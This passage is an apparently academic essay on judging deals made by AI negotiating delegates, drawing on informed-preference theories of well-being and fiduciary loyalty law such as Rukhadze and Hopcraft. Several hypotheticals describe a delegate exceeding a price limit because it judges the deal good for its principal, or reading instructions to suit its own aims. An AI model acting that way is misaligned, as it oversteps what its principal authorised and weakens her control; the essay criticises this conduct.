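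OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, making faithfulness to human intent its foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models must understand what people intend and value, not simply follow instructions literally. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* explains that, in the company's view, models that apply instructions word for word fail in situations nobody foresaw, while models that secretly decide what people want deep down become paternalistic. A model may predict what its user would choose, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has made.

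OpenAI is stricter when a model acts in its user's place. In an example that Clubic describes, a model must propose precise terms before booking a business trip to London, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It must then never exceed those limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

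The two companies differ most over how firm a limit should be. OpenAI sets a boundary, whereas Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement and asks Claude to weigh several considerations. But Anthropic accepts that firm rules work better in some cases, including when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Negotiation is a clear example, since the other side has an incentive to persuade a delegate that its principal would love the deal. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports treating price limits as firm.

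Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its models to override a clear commercial instruction when they infer that doing so would make the user better off. Under OpenAI's rules, the engineer's delegate should have asked her about the offer of $100 with guaranteed work. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a detailed comparison of the old and new versions, that the model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity the user might want. Anthropic's guidance supports the same approach, though less directly. Anthropic also agrees with DeMott about the buyer whom the agent considers more deserving. Its guidance says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but should not represent that party's interests.

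These rules are closer to section 2.02 than they may look, even though that section sometimes lets an agent go beyond the literal words. In the London example, the model has explicitly set out the budget as a limit, so the figure's meaning is known, and a known meaning also governs under section 2.02. A figure that Ana mentions in passing when she asks for an espresso machine is less clear, so the sensible response is to ask about it.

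The published examples are of limited help with hard cases. thezvi complains that in many of the new ones, several principles lead to the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do when the principles conflict. The invented bereavement is a fair illustration, because it would be wrong under any of the standards. The documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

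### When the delegate misreads its principal

A delegate that acts on its understanding of what its principal wants will sometimes be wrong, however good it is at inferring preferences. The usual reply is that it should ask whenever a reasonable person would be in doubt, and some arithmetic shows how far this reply goes. Suppose the engineer's delegate is 90% sure that she values the guarantee of further work at $8,000, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she would give nothing for it. If it accepts the trade without asking, it gains her $3,000 in the first case and loses her $5,000 in the second, so her expected gain is

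0.9 × $3,000 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $2,200

If the delegate asks first, she can decline the trade when she does not want it, and the expected gain rises to $2,700. Asking is worth $500 to her even though the delegate was already 90% sure of the answer.

The client might withdraw the offer while the delegate waits. If the probability of this is *q*, and the plain contract at $110 remains available, asking is worth $2,700 × (1 − *q*), which is better than accepting at once as long as *q* is below about 18.5%. Few clients would withdraw a good offer because the other side took ten minutes to reply, so the duty to ask applies in most cases.

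It does not cover a principal who is on a long flight when the offer is about to expire. On these numbers the delegate should accept, though a defender of the instruction standard would say it should not. Greenawalt suggests a reason for caution even on the current-preference standard. When an instruction could mean two things, it can be wiser to act on the less likely meaning if the wording makes it riskier to act wrongly on the likelier one. A principal who finds that her delegate wrongly guessed she would accept a deal below her stated floor may never again trust it with an important negotiation. The $5,000 in the calculation does not account for that loss of trust.

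A delegate may also infer whatever suits its own aims. One trained to reach agreements may be too ready to conclude that its principal is in a hurry. Section 2.02 partly addresses this by making the agent's fiduciary duty part of the context in which it must read its instructions. A reading that favors the agent's interests over the principal's is not reasonable. In an example DeMott suggested to Greenawalt, Cheryl needs two more points in her last college game to break a scoring record and earn a higher professional salary. This gives her a strong motive, unrelated to winning the game, to decide that "Don't shoot" did not apply to her. Where an agent profits directly from a deal, separate rules on self-dealing apply.

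Good faith is hard to verify from outside, so it helps if the delegate states its assumptions in advance. In an example from the revised Model Spec, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, but it must make those assumptions visible and let the person correct them (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). The engineer's delegate could have told her before the talks began that it assumed she would accept a lower rate in return for guaranteed work. The same statement is much weaker evidence of good faith if the delegate first makes it after signing, when it has a deal to justify.

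Another worry is that what a person wants now may be a passing mood. OpenAI addresses this in another example from Clubic, in which a user has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model asks once whether he wants to make an exception, and places the order if he says yes. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it doesn't ask. Suppose the engineer, furious after a bad phone call, tells her delegate to take the next offer whatever it is. On this approach, the delegate would check once and then do as she says. One question protects her only modestly against acting in anger, but a delegate that kept refusing until she calmed down would be deciding for her which of her moods counted.

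Mistakes of fact are harder to handle. Ana values the espresso machine at $5,600 because she does not know how often the model breaks down. Suppose the seller holds out for $5,200, and her delegate asks whether she will raise her $5,000 limit. She agrees, expecting to be $400 better off. If she knew the breakdown rate, she would value the machine at $5,100 and refuse.

If the delegate knows the breakdown rate, it should tell Ana, as agents generally must when they have facts they know the principal would want. Her preferences then change, and the current-preference standard gives the right answer. But if the delegate doesn't know the rate either, asking her doesn't help. It has understood her correctly, acted in good faith and obtained her agreement to the price. The deal therefore meets the current-preference standard, even though Ana has paid $100 more than she would have if she had known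 how often the machine breaks down.

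## The case for judging by what a fully informed principal would want

People who would judge deals by informed preferences can explain what went wrong when Ana paid $5,200 for her espresso machine. She wanted it at that price only because she did not know how often it breaks down, and getting what she wanted left her worse off. Neither disobedience nor a misreading explains that outcome.

### Why philosophers gave up on actual preferences

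The idea of judging by informed preferences comes from a long debate about well-being. Misinformed desires are easy counterexamples to the simplest desire-based theory, which holds that a person benefits whenever she gets what she wants. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that, unknown to him, contains petrol. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot without feelings.

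People can also undervalue things they know too little about. As Sobel points out, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it. Ana's service contract is a milder case, since she would value it more if she knew the breakdown rate.

Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind the move to informed preferences. One is that a person's good must have some connection to what moves her, because otherwise it is hard to see why it is *her* good. The other is that the motivations she would have if she properly understood the facts are better than those she has while mistaken. A full-information theory respects both because it starts from the person's own motivations and corrects them in light of the facts. The link to motivation also separates informed preferences from what Gabriel calls interests, which are good for a person even if she would not want them under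 any conditions.

### From Sidgwick's forecast to Harsanyi's true preferences

Henry Sidgwick gave an early version in *The Methods of Ethics*. In the passage that Sobel quotes, Sidgwick describes the desirable as what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. The emotional forecast matters because the engineer may know that a contract means ten months of night calls and still have little idea how she will feel in the eighth month.

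Sidgwick's forecast includes too much information for judging deals. With it, Ana would know whether her own machine will fail, so luck would decide whether her purchase counted as a good deal. Under the informed-preference standard, she knows the breakdown rate but not whether her own machine will fail.

Richard Brandt replaced the forecast with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person repeatedly and vividly represents to herself all the available information that could change her desires. This information comes from the accepted science of the day, whatever publicly accessible evidence supports, and logic. A desire is rational if she would have it at the end of this process. Loeb quotes Brandt's summary of it as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

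Brandt's restriction to accessible evidence affects how we judge Ana's purchase. If a trade magazine has published the breakdown rate, his procedure lowers her valuation of the machine from $5,600 to $5,100. If the rate appears only in the manufacturer's private repair records, her valuation stays at $5,600 and buying at $5,200 was rational.

The economist John Harsanyi put no such limit on the facts. He distinguished the manifest preferences a person shows in her behaviour from her true preferences, which are those she would have if she had all the relevant factual information, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The third condition would set aside the order the engineer gave in anger, but it also gives considerable power to whoever decides which states of mind qualify.

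James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) sets a less demanding standard than Harsanyi's. The desires that count are those a person would have if she appreciated the true nature of their objects, so she must understand what she would be getting but need not know everything. This is close to ordinary commercial good sense, and for a purchase like Ana's it probably gives the same answers as Harsanyi's test with much less work.

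### The informed adviser

All these versions share the problem that information changes people as well as their opinions. Suppose full information includes everything there is to know about maintaining this model of espresso machine. A fully informed Ana would hear a worn seal a week before it failed and replace it herself for a few dollars. The service contract would be worth perhaps $200 to her, so she would refuse to buy it for $900. But the real Ana cannot tell a worn seal from a noisy grinder. The informed Ana would advise her to pay the $900, because the contract is worth $1,400 to someone with no skill at repairs.

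So judging a deal by what an informed Ana would choose for herself can lead to the opposite verdict from judging it by what she would advise the actual Ana to do. The first approach commits what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, which is defining something by what would be true under ideal conditions when those conditions change the answer.

Peter Railton designed his theory to avoid this. In "Facts and Values" (1986), he held that a person's good consists in what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed and free of errors in reasoning. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes a parallel passage from his "Moral Realism", published the same year as "Facts and Values". In that passage, Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings,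 and calls this informed version A+. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, an informed version of him, would want him to want clear fluids instead. Lonnie-Plus need not be thirsty himself, because the question is only what he would want for someone in Lonnie's state.

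The adviser version suits delegated bargaining much better, because the people a delegate makes deals for will have to live with those deals without the adviser's full information. It needs one adjustment. Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, notes that not everything an informed person would want for herself is part of her own good. Informed Ana might want to overpay a seller who is about to lose his shop. A theory of well-being has to exclude such wishes, but a standard for judging deals can include them, because a delegate that carries out its principal's generosity is serving her even if she ends up poorer.

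### The standard as a test, and the facts it depends on

Let *F* be the facts that an evaluator adds to what the principal knew, and *R* the errors of reasoning that the evaluator corrects. Write *u* for the ranking of deals that an adviser with these corrections would give on behalf of the actual principal. Let *M* be the deals that the mandate allowed and that diligent bargaining could have secured. Then deal *x* is acceptable if

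*u*(*x* | *F*, *R*) ≥ *u*(*y* | *F*, *R*) for every deal *y* in *M*

The corrected preferences must rank *x* at least as high as the best deal the mandate allowed. *M* has to exclude deals the other side would never have made, such as selling the machine for $1, which Ana's mandate allowed. But *x* does not have to be in *M*, so a deal can pass even if the principal's instructions ruled it out.

Suppose Ana's delegate had bought the machine and the three-year service contract together for $5,800. Her mandate covered only the machine, and the best deal available within it was the machine for $4,600. The package looks suspiciously good for the seller, whose surplus rises from $200 to $1,100. The table shows Ana's surplus from each deal as the evaluator takes more facts into account. The last row shows her surplus if repairs under the contract took six weeks, which would lower the contract's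 informed value from $1,400 to $1,000.

| Facts added to what Ana knew | Ana's surplus, machine alone at $4,600 | Ana's surplus, package at $5,800 | Verdict on the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $700 | Fails |
| Breakdown rate | $500 | $700 | Passes |
| Breakdown rate and slow repairs | $500 | $300 | Fails |

The verdict changes twice although the deal stays the same. A seller's delegate defending the package would want the evaluator to stop at the second row, and an honest evaluator who had not heard about the repairs would stop there too. Because the standard is full information, the evaluator should in principle include every fact that existed, but can include only those that somebody has found. A verdict should therefore come with a list of the facts used.

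More information can also count against a deal that looks good. The engineer's trade of $10 an hour for guaranteed follow-on work has a positive expected value only if the guarantee has more than a 62.5% chance of holding. If her client has honoured three of its last five such guarantees, and that record is a fair guide, her expected gain is 0.6 × $8,000 − $5,000 = −$200. The deal would then fail the informed-preference standard, even though she and her delegate might have approved it and it might have passed the current-preference standard.

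### Whether one mind could hold all the facts

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, the informed adviser has to know what each would be like. A report of what it is like to be a parent or a monk leaves out much of what she needs. If she instead lived through each life in turn, she would no longer be the same person by the second, and some experiences depend on not having had others.

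Sobel's example is a first kiss. A person has many possible first kisses, but nobody who has already experienced several can find out what the next would be like as a first. One could give the adviser amnesia after each life and restore all the memories at the end, but nobody knows what remembering hundreds of lives at once would do to a mind, or why its preferences should then have authority. Sobel also worried that the adviser might regard its ordinary self much as we would regard ourselves after a severe brain injury, and might not wish that self a long life.

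Rosati's objection concerns the adviser's identity. How people react to a fact depends on their temperament, so a timid person and a bold one can respond differently to the same information about a risky career. To appreciate every life open to the actual person, the adviser would need capacities and traits that person lacks. It is then unclear why the person should treat the adviser as an authority rather than a well-informed stranger. Sobel made a related point, quoted in Murphy (1999), that the limits these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things as we do.

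Most deals avoid these objections because judging them requires so little of the adviser. Ana has to compare a machine with a service contract to the same machine without one. She needs to know the breakdown rate, the cost of repairs, how long they take and the sales she would lose while waiting. She can consider all of these together, without having to live through two lives to compare them.

A delegate might also negotiate larger deals, such as its principal's move to another country or a five-year contract that would end her freelance career. There may be no determinate answer to what the engineer would want if she knew first-hand what both careers were like, and a delegate that reports one is guessing. In the 2009 article, Sobel still regards informed-desire accounts as the most plausible theories of well-being available, but he admits that this kind of criticism is serious.

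### The same facts, told differently

Someone has to present the facts, even if the list is short. Brandt's procedure requires a person to represent each fact vividly, but Velleman objected that she can represent the same fact in many ways, which can lead her to different desires. Unless the procedure specifies a representation, it does not specify which desires she will end up with.

Ana's missing fact shows how easily this happens. If one machine in five breaks down each year, one can tell her that four machines in five will run all year without trouble. One can equally tell her that the chance of at least one breakdown during a three-year contract is

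1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

assuming that each year's risk is independent of the last. Or one can describe a Saturday morning with a queue at the counter and no coffee. These are all accurate, and it would be surprising if they led her to put the same price on a service contract.

Simon (1991), in *Lawyer Advice and Client Autonomy*, illustrates the problem with a case from his own practice. His client, whom he calls Mrs. Jones, was a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Simon had little experience of criminal cases, so he brought in a friend who had plenty. The prosecutor offered a plea bargain, and Simon went through the arguments with Mrs. Jones and her minister. He finished by saying that the plea would probably have no bad practical consequences but would not be complete justice. They said they wanted justice and turned down the plea.

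His friend could hardly believe it and asked to speak to her himself. He did not tell her what to do either, and he covered the same considerations. But he left the disadvantages of a trial until last, whereas Simon had put them first. He also described the remote possibility of jail in slightly more detail and left out the remark about justice, and Mrs. Jones took the plea.

Simon examines an influential view that a lawyer serves a client's autonomy by giving her information that improves her understanding while minimizing the influence of the lawyer's own views. Both men who spoke to Mrs. Jones could claim to have done this. The story is one lawyer's recollection of one client, and the two accounts she heard did not contain exactly the same information, since one included extra detail about jail. She may also have thought harder the second time. Still, if someone had asked that morning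 what she would want when fully informed, the answer seems to have depended on who spoke to her last.

A defender of informed preferences can reply that the facts should be presented in more than one way. Ana's delegate could consider how she would react to the yearly figure, the three-year figure and the likely cost in lost sales. If she would want the package under every fair presentation, her informed preference is clear enough. If her answer changes with the presentation, as Mrs. Jones's did, the evaluator should conclude that she has no settled informed preference about the package, rather than pick the presentation that gives a convenient result. This seems a good answer to Velleman, but it means the standard gives no verdict in the close cases where people would most like one.

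### Why correct the preferences at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) attacks the motive for correcting preferences. His main analogy, which Sobel sets out at length, is to a watch. Changing a watch's battery before relying on it makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a better watch tracks it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to improve the watch. Enoch argues that correcting people's desires likewise makes sense if desires are evidence of what is good for them, but not if the desires themselves make things good for them.

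He concludes that these theories face a dilemma. They naturally start from a person's actual desires, which give absurd results in cases like the petrol. Informed desires give better results, but nothing in the theories themselves justifies preferring them. Theorists adopt them only to match judgements about people's good that they had already reached in some other way.

Sobel replies that there is a good reason to consult a person's informed desires. When she wants something under a false belief, she wants the thing as she imagines it rather than as it is. Informing her makes the desire more truly about the thing itself. He compares this with a careful taste test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers clean the palate between samples and vary the order, and they can do so without any prior idea of which flavour should win.

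Sobel also denies that informed desires are alien to the person. Travellers ask local people which restaurants are good without feeling that foreign desires are being imposed on them. Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Enoch's original article exempted theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary concept of value, and Sobel observes that several leading theorists do.

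For judging deals, Sobel's reply seems sufficient. Ana wanted a machine that breaks down less often than the one bought for $5,200, and an evaluator can say so without an independent theory of what is good for her. In any case, Enoch's argument matters less here than in philosophy, because an evaluator can treat Ana's preferences purely as evidence of what is good for her, and Enoch agrees that evidence is worth improving. But an evaluator who does this can no longer claim to be deferring to her wishes.

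### The rational self within

Besides adding facts, the correction removes errors of reasoning. Economists have tried hardest to carry out this second part, *R*. When people's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists treat some of those choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes each person has a perfectly rational inner self whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology, and they find no good reason to believe such a self exists.

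An experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler bears directly on reservation values. They offered one group of students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave the mug to another group and asked at what price each student would sell it back. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with cash, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The difference is hard to justify, but no missing fact would show which figure is the mistake. If a delegate sells such a mug for $5, its principal has gained $1.88 or lost $2.12, depending on which valuation is used.

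Infante and colleagues make the same point with SuperReasoner, a version of an ordinary man called Joe who has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. Joe tends to choose whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently, cake or fruit. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake. But if nothing in his reasoning settles how much weight to give each, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without breaking any rule of logic, and his choice may also depend on the display.

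Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, whose proposal Infante and colleagues also describe, consider a case very close to a delegate's. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical risks. Bleichrodt and his co-authors would use those answers to estimate how strongly the patient overreacts to losses and misjudges probabilities, then remove both effects and choose the treatment that is best under the corrected model. A delegate could do the same if it had only a short intake interview to work from and its principal was on a long flight, but it would be acting on preferences that the principal has never expressed and might not recognise.

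Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purified, or corrected, preferences without assuming a hidden reasoner inside the person. He distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality, which is roughly whether someone's attitudes fit together, and argues that the structural kind can explain what a corrected preference is. This answers the psychological complaint, but it does not determine whether the right valuation is $3.12 or $7.12, since a person could consistently hold either.

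Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly errors. Shoppers who face complicated energy tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest supplier of an identical product, and it is reasonable to call that a mistake. Ana also makes a mistake if she adds three yearly risks of 20% and gets 60%. An evaluator can therefore freely correct a person's facts and arithmetic, but should be very reluctant to make any change that looks like correcting their attitude to risk or loss. If the corrections don't establish which of two deals the principal would prefer, the evaluator has to fall back on what she said or on what she wanted at the time.

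### A theory of someone's good is not a licence

The informed-preference theories are accounts of what is good for a person. Critics often call them paternalistic because they seem to let one person overrule another for her own good, but none of them includes that claim. What others may do about a person's good is a separate question. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, addresses part of that question by asking what others should promote on a person's behalf when they take her into account morally. Infante and colleagues likewise separate the measurement of welfare from the case for intervening.

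One can consistently accept purified preferences as a tool for assessing welfare and object to some ways of promoting it, as the philosopher Daniel Hausman does. In work with Brynn Welch, he objects to policies that exploit flaws in people's decision-making, even for their benefit, because this reduces their control over their own choices. Hausman and Welch argue that rational persuasion leaves that control intact.

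Lawyers work under a rule of this kind. Under the New York rule reprinted in H2O's *Practical Application of Rules and Research*, the client decides how to plead after consulting the lawyer. The same collection includes an essay by Abbe Smith, a defence lawyer, about a 19-year-old client she calls Benny, who was charged with armed carjacking. The police had caught him in the stolen car within ten minutes of the owner's call. Smith thinks that when a trial would be ruinous and a young client does not understand this, his lawyer must get through to him. She can push hard, but Benny still decides how to plead.

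The person doing the correcting may also overlook part of what is good for someone else. Kruse (2011), in *Engaged Client-Centered Representation and the Moral Foundations of the Lawyer-Client Relationship*, observes that legal training leads lawyers to overvalue their clients' legal rights compared with the clients' relationships, reputations and commitments. A delegate built to negotiate may well have a similar bias towards whatever it can price. It could give no weight to the neighbour its principal would have to disappoint, and sincerely conclude that she would take the extra $400 if she were informed.

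The charge of paternalism therefore doesn't apply to the theories themselves, but it can apply to a delegate that acts on them. Using informed preferences to review a finished deal imposes nothing on anyone. If an evaluator decides that the $5,800 package, with its service contract, was good for Ana, that decision doesn't make her buy it. But developers and principals will train and choose delegates partly by the results of such reviews. If an evaluator passes a forbidden deal whenever it thinks an informed principal would have liked it, delegates will make more forbidden deals, and the evaluator will in effect have given them a permission that the theories don't give. One way to avoid this is to use the standard to find bad deals, such as Ana's purchase at $5,200, but not to excuse broken instructions.

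The licence would rarely be needed, since a delegate that knows the breakdown rate can usually tell Ana. Whether she then consents to the deal is a separate question. If the delegate cannot reach her before the offer expires, it is in the physician's position and has little to rely on except its best estimate of what she would say.

A principal may hear the facts and still disagree. Suppose Ana learns the breakdown rate and still wants the machine at $5,200 because it is the one her old employer used. Someone determined to protect her could argue that she has not taken in the facts vividly enough, and Brandt's call for repeated, vivid representation would support that argument. Without some limit, no disagreement would ever count as informed. A workable version of the standard would have to settle in advance which facts she needs and what counts as a fair explanation of them. Once she has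 had that explanation, her answer is her informed preference, and the delegate should buy the machine.

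## The case for judging loyalty and consent

Suppose Ana's delegate buys the espresso machine for $4,600, apparently the best price available. The price is within her $5,000 limit, she wants the machine at that price, and she would still want it if she knew how often it breaks down. The deal therefore meets all three preference standards. But nobody told Ana that the seller paid a $100 commission to the company that runs her delegate.

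A human buying agent who took that commission would have to hand it over to Ana, even if the price was good, because fiduciary law puts loyalty before results. People who would judge AI delegates the same way ask whether anyone bargaining for the principal had a conflicting interest and, if so, whether the principal agreed to it after hearing the facts.

They have a practical reason for starting there. The seller kept only $4,500 of Ana's money, so he might have sold her the machine for that price. Or he might have refused, because the commission came out of a marketing budget that he could not spend on discounts. Only he and the delegate's company can know which is true, and both would prefer her to believe that he would have refused.

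### The no-conflict and no-profit rules

A fiduciary must avoid any position in which his own interest may conflict with his duty (the no-conflict rule), and he must not keep a profit that he makes from his position (the no-profit rule). The principal can release him from either rule, but only by giving fully informed consent. Seven judges of the UK Supreme Court re-examined both rules in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), and Lord Briggs, writing for the majority, traced them to *Keech v Sandford* (1726).

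In *Keech*, a trustee held a lease of a market's profits on behalf of a child. He asked the landlord to renew it for the child, but the landlord refused, and the trustee then took the new lease for himself. Lord Chancellor King did not accuse him of fraud, and the child could not have had the lease anyway, but King ordered the trustee to assign it to the child and account for the profits. He admitted that it might seem hard to bar the trustee when anyone else could have taken the lease. Lord Leggatt, who wrote separately in *Rukhadze*, spelled out King's implicit worry that a trustee who stands to gain from a refusal may engineer one, or may not try very hard to avoid one.

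*Boardman v Phipps*, decided by the House of Lords in the 1960s, is a harder case. Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority stake in a textile company. While acting for the trustees, he learned that the company was badly managed and that its shares were worth much more than their price. The trust had neither the power nor the money to buy more. Boardman and one of the beneficiaries bought nearly all the other shares themselves, took control and sold off parts of the business. Every shareholder, including the trust, made a substantial return.

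Another beneficiary sued, and the House of Lords held by three votes to two that Boardman and his partner had to account for their profits. They had used information and an opportunity they gained by acting for the trust, and had not obtained the trustees' informed consent. But the courts gave them a "liberal" allowance for their skill and work.

Boardman had to account for his profits even though the trust had gained from what he did. English courts don't ask whether the principal lost anything, because an order to account for profits gives the principal a gain that, in equity, already belonged to the principal, rather than compensation for a loss. The rule is meant to remove temptation. Lord Herschell, in an earlier case that Lord Briggs quotes, based it on the danger that interest will sway a fiduciary, "human nature being what it is", and doubted that it was a moral principle.

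Lord Briggs added that if a fiduciary could keep his profit by showing that he had done no harm, the principal would have to fight an expensive case about hypothetical events. The fiduciary would know far more about those events, and few principals would take the risk.

The rule has limits. A director of a car company can bet on horses in his spare time and keep his winnings, but a director of a racing stable needs the company's consent if he bets on what he learns at work. By analogy, the company behind Ana's delegate could sell her accounting software at a profit, but it could not sell other café suppliers the fact that she would pay $5,600 for a machine.

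### Should a good result excuse a conflict?

American trust law has an especially blunt version, the "no further inquiry" rule. Once a beneficiary shows that a trustee dealt with the trust for his own benefit without permission, the court can set the transaction aside without asking whether it was fair. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (John Langbein, 2005) proposes relaxing this rule. Courts would still presume that a conflicted transaction was wrongful, but the trustee could defend it by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

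Langbein argues that the strict rule arose when courts were poor at finding facts and trustees could easily hide what they had done. Trustees now keep records, and litigants can demand to see them. He also points out that the law has made so many exceptions that it no longer treats every shared interest as dangerous. For instance, it lets bank trustees use some of their own bank's services. Company law has also moved away from a flat ban on directors' conflicts of interest. In his view, requiring trustees to have no personal interest in a deal now deters deals that would help the people the rule protects.

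Melanie Leslie replied the same year, in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*, that trust beneficiaries are much less able than shareholders to protect themselves. They often know little about what the trustee is doing, and they cannot sell their interest and leave. Under Langbein's test, they would have to pay to litigate whether a deal was fair, while the trustee held most of the evidence. A trustee who has found a good deal that involves a conflict of interest can already ask the beneficiaries or a court to approve it beforehand. Leslie also thought that a clear prohibition supports a professional norm against self-dealing, and that a best-interest defence would make it easier for trustees to justify self-dealing to themselves.

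The main question is whether an outsider can reliably tell a good deal made under a conflict of interest from a bad one. An AI delegate can log every message it sends, but the log would not show what price the seller would have taken, or whether the delegate's company had trained it to stop pushing at $4,600, so it gives Langbein less support than it might seem to. Ana is also at least as poor a monitor as Leslie's beneficiaries. Leslie seems to have the better argument about side payments, because the delegate's company loses very little by asking for consent first. Langbein is more persuasive about unavoidable conflicts of interest. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has some interest in its delegates finishing quickly, and setting aside every deal on that ground would make delegation impossible.

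### "I would have made the profit anyway"

*Rukhadze* was a hard case for the strict rule. Arkadi Patarkatsishvili, a very wealthy Georgian businessman, died in February 2008, leaving assets around the world that were often hidden. An investment firm began helping his family recover them while negotiating a contract for the work. Three senior men at the firm and a related partnership decided to win the contract for themselves. They disparaged the firm's owner to the family, left in May 2011, carried on the recovery work and signed their own agreement in October 2012. The trial judge found that they had made net profits of $179 million.

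The three men asked the court to add a "but for" test, under which they would owe only the profits that they could not have made without breaching their duties. They argued that they could have resigned earlier, behaved impeccably and won the same contract. Their fallback argument, based on consent, was that they should pay no more than half the profits, because the trial judge had found that the two sides would most likely have agreed to an equal split if there had been no breach.

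Lord Briggs rejected both arguments. He relied on a mining case, *Gray v New Augarita Porcupine Mines*, in which a director had not fully disclosed his interest in an agreement but said that the company would have made it anyway. Lord Radcliffe had conceded that there might be some truth in this but called it "an irrelevant speculation". Lord Briggs wrote that a profit is still unauthorised even if the principal would have authorised it on request. A court asks only whether the profit owed its existence, to a significant extent, to something the fiduciary had or did in that role.

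The men received an allowance of 25% for their work, skill and risk, which left them owing $134 million plus interest. Half of the profits would have been about $90 million. The finding that their principals would probably have agreed to an equal split did not reduce what they owed, although evidence of hypothetical consent rarely gets much stronger.

All seven judges dismissed the appeal, but they did not agree on why. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the separate opinions, Lord Leggatt thought the law already included a "but for" test, which the men failed because all their profits came from exploiting an opportunity that was not theirs. Lord Burrows saw good policy reasons for ignoring profits that a wrongdoer might have made lawfully. Lady Rose thought any change was a matter for Parliament. Wilde, in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, questions both the approach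 and the outcome, at least in part. The theory behind the rule remains open to argument, but none of the seven judges accepted "they would have agreed" as a defence.

### When an intermediary owes loyalty at all

These rules bind only fiduciaries, and many people who help arrange deals are not. In the UK Supreme Court case *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), customers had bought cars on credit through dealers who arranged the finance and took commissions from the lenders. The customers either never heard about the commissions or heard only that one might be paid. They claimed that the commissions were bribes or secret profits. They won in the Court of Appeal but lost on both points in the Supreme Court.

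The court held that a person becomes a fiduciary by taking responsibility for someone else's property or affairs when he knows, or ought to know, that the other person will expect loyalty in return. The car dealers had not done this. Each was plainly trying to sell a car, had no authority to sign anything for the customer, and had never suggested that it was putting its own interests aside. On this view, a promise to find somebody the best deal is not a promise of selfless loyalty. Paying a commission to someone who makes only that promise is not the tort of bribery, because the tort requires the recipient to be a fiduciary.

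One customer, Mr Johnson, still recovered the commission under a consumer credit statute that lets courts reopen unfair lending relationships. The commission was 55% of the total he was charged for the credit. His paperwork also implied that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when in fact one lender had the right of first refusal. The statutory test involves many factors, and the court said that non-disclosure alone would not always be enough.

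*Hopcraft* suggests a rough line for AI delegates. An assistant that a retailer puts on its own website is in the car dealer's position, and no sensible shopper would expect it to set aside the retailer's interests. A delegate that a company sells to Ana as her negotiator, with power to buy in her name, looks much more like an agent. Free shopping assistants funded by commissions fall between the two, and a court would look closely at the contract and at what the company had led users to expect.

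The court's reasoning is weak on this point. In *UK Supreme Court on Fiduciaries (Again)*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hoyle (2025) observed that most modern fiduciaries are professionals who take on the role only because they are paid. A commercial motive cannot by itself show that someone owes no loyalty, or solicitors would owe none. An intermediary's duty of loyalty depends on whether the customer can reasonably expect the intermediary to put that motive aside while doing the job.

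### Consent before, consent after and consent imagined

The principal must know more than that a payment exists. Lord Briggs made clear in *Rukhadze* that a principal may know all about a profit without having agreed that the fiduciary can keep it. *Hopcraft* requires disclosure of all the material facts, and how much that involves depends on the circumstances. The court also overruled an earlier decision that had treated partly disclosed payments more leniently. Wilberforce Chambers calls these "half-secret" commissions. The seller's $100 payment on this machine would be a typical example if Ana's terms of service said only that the company "may receive fees from sellers".

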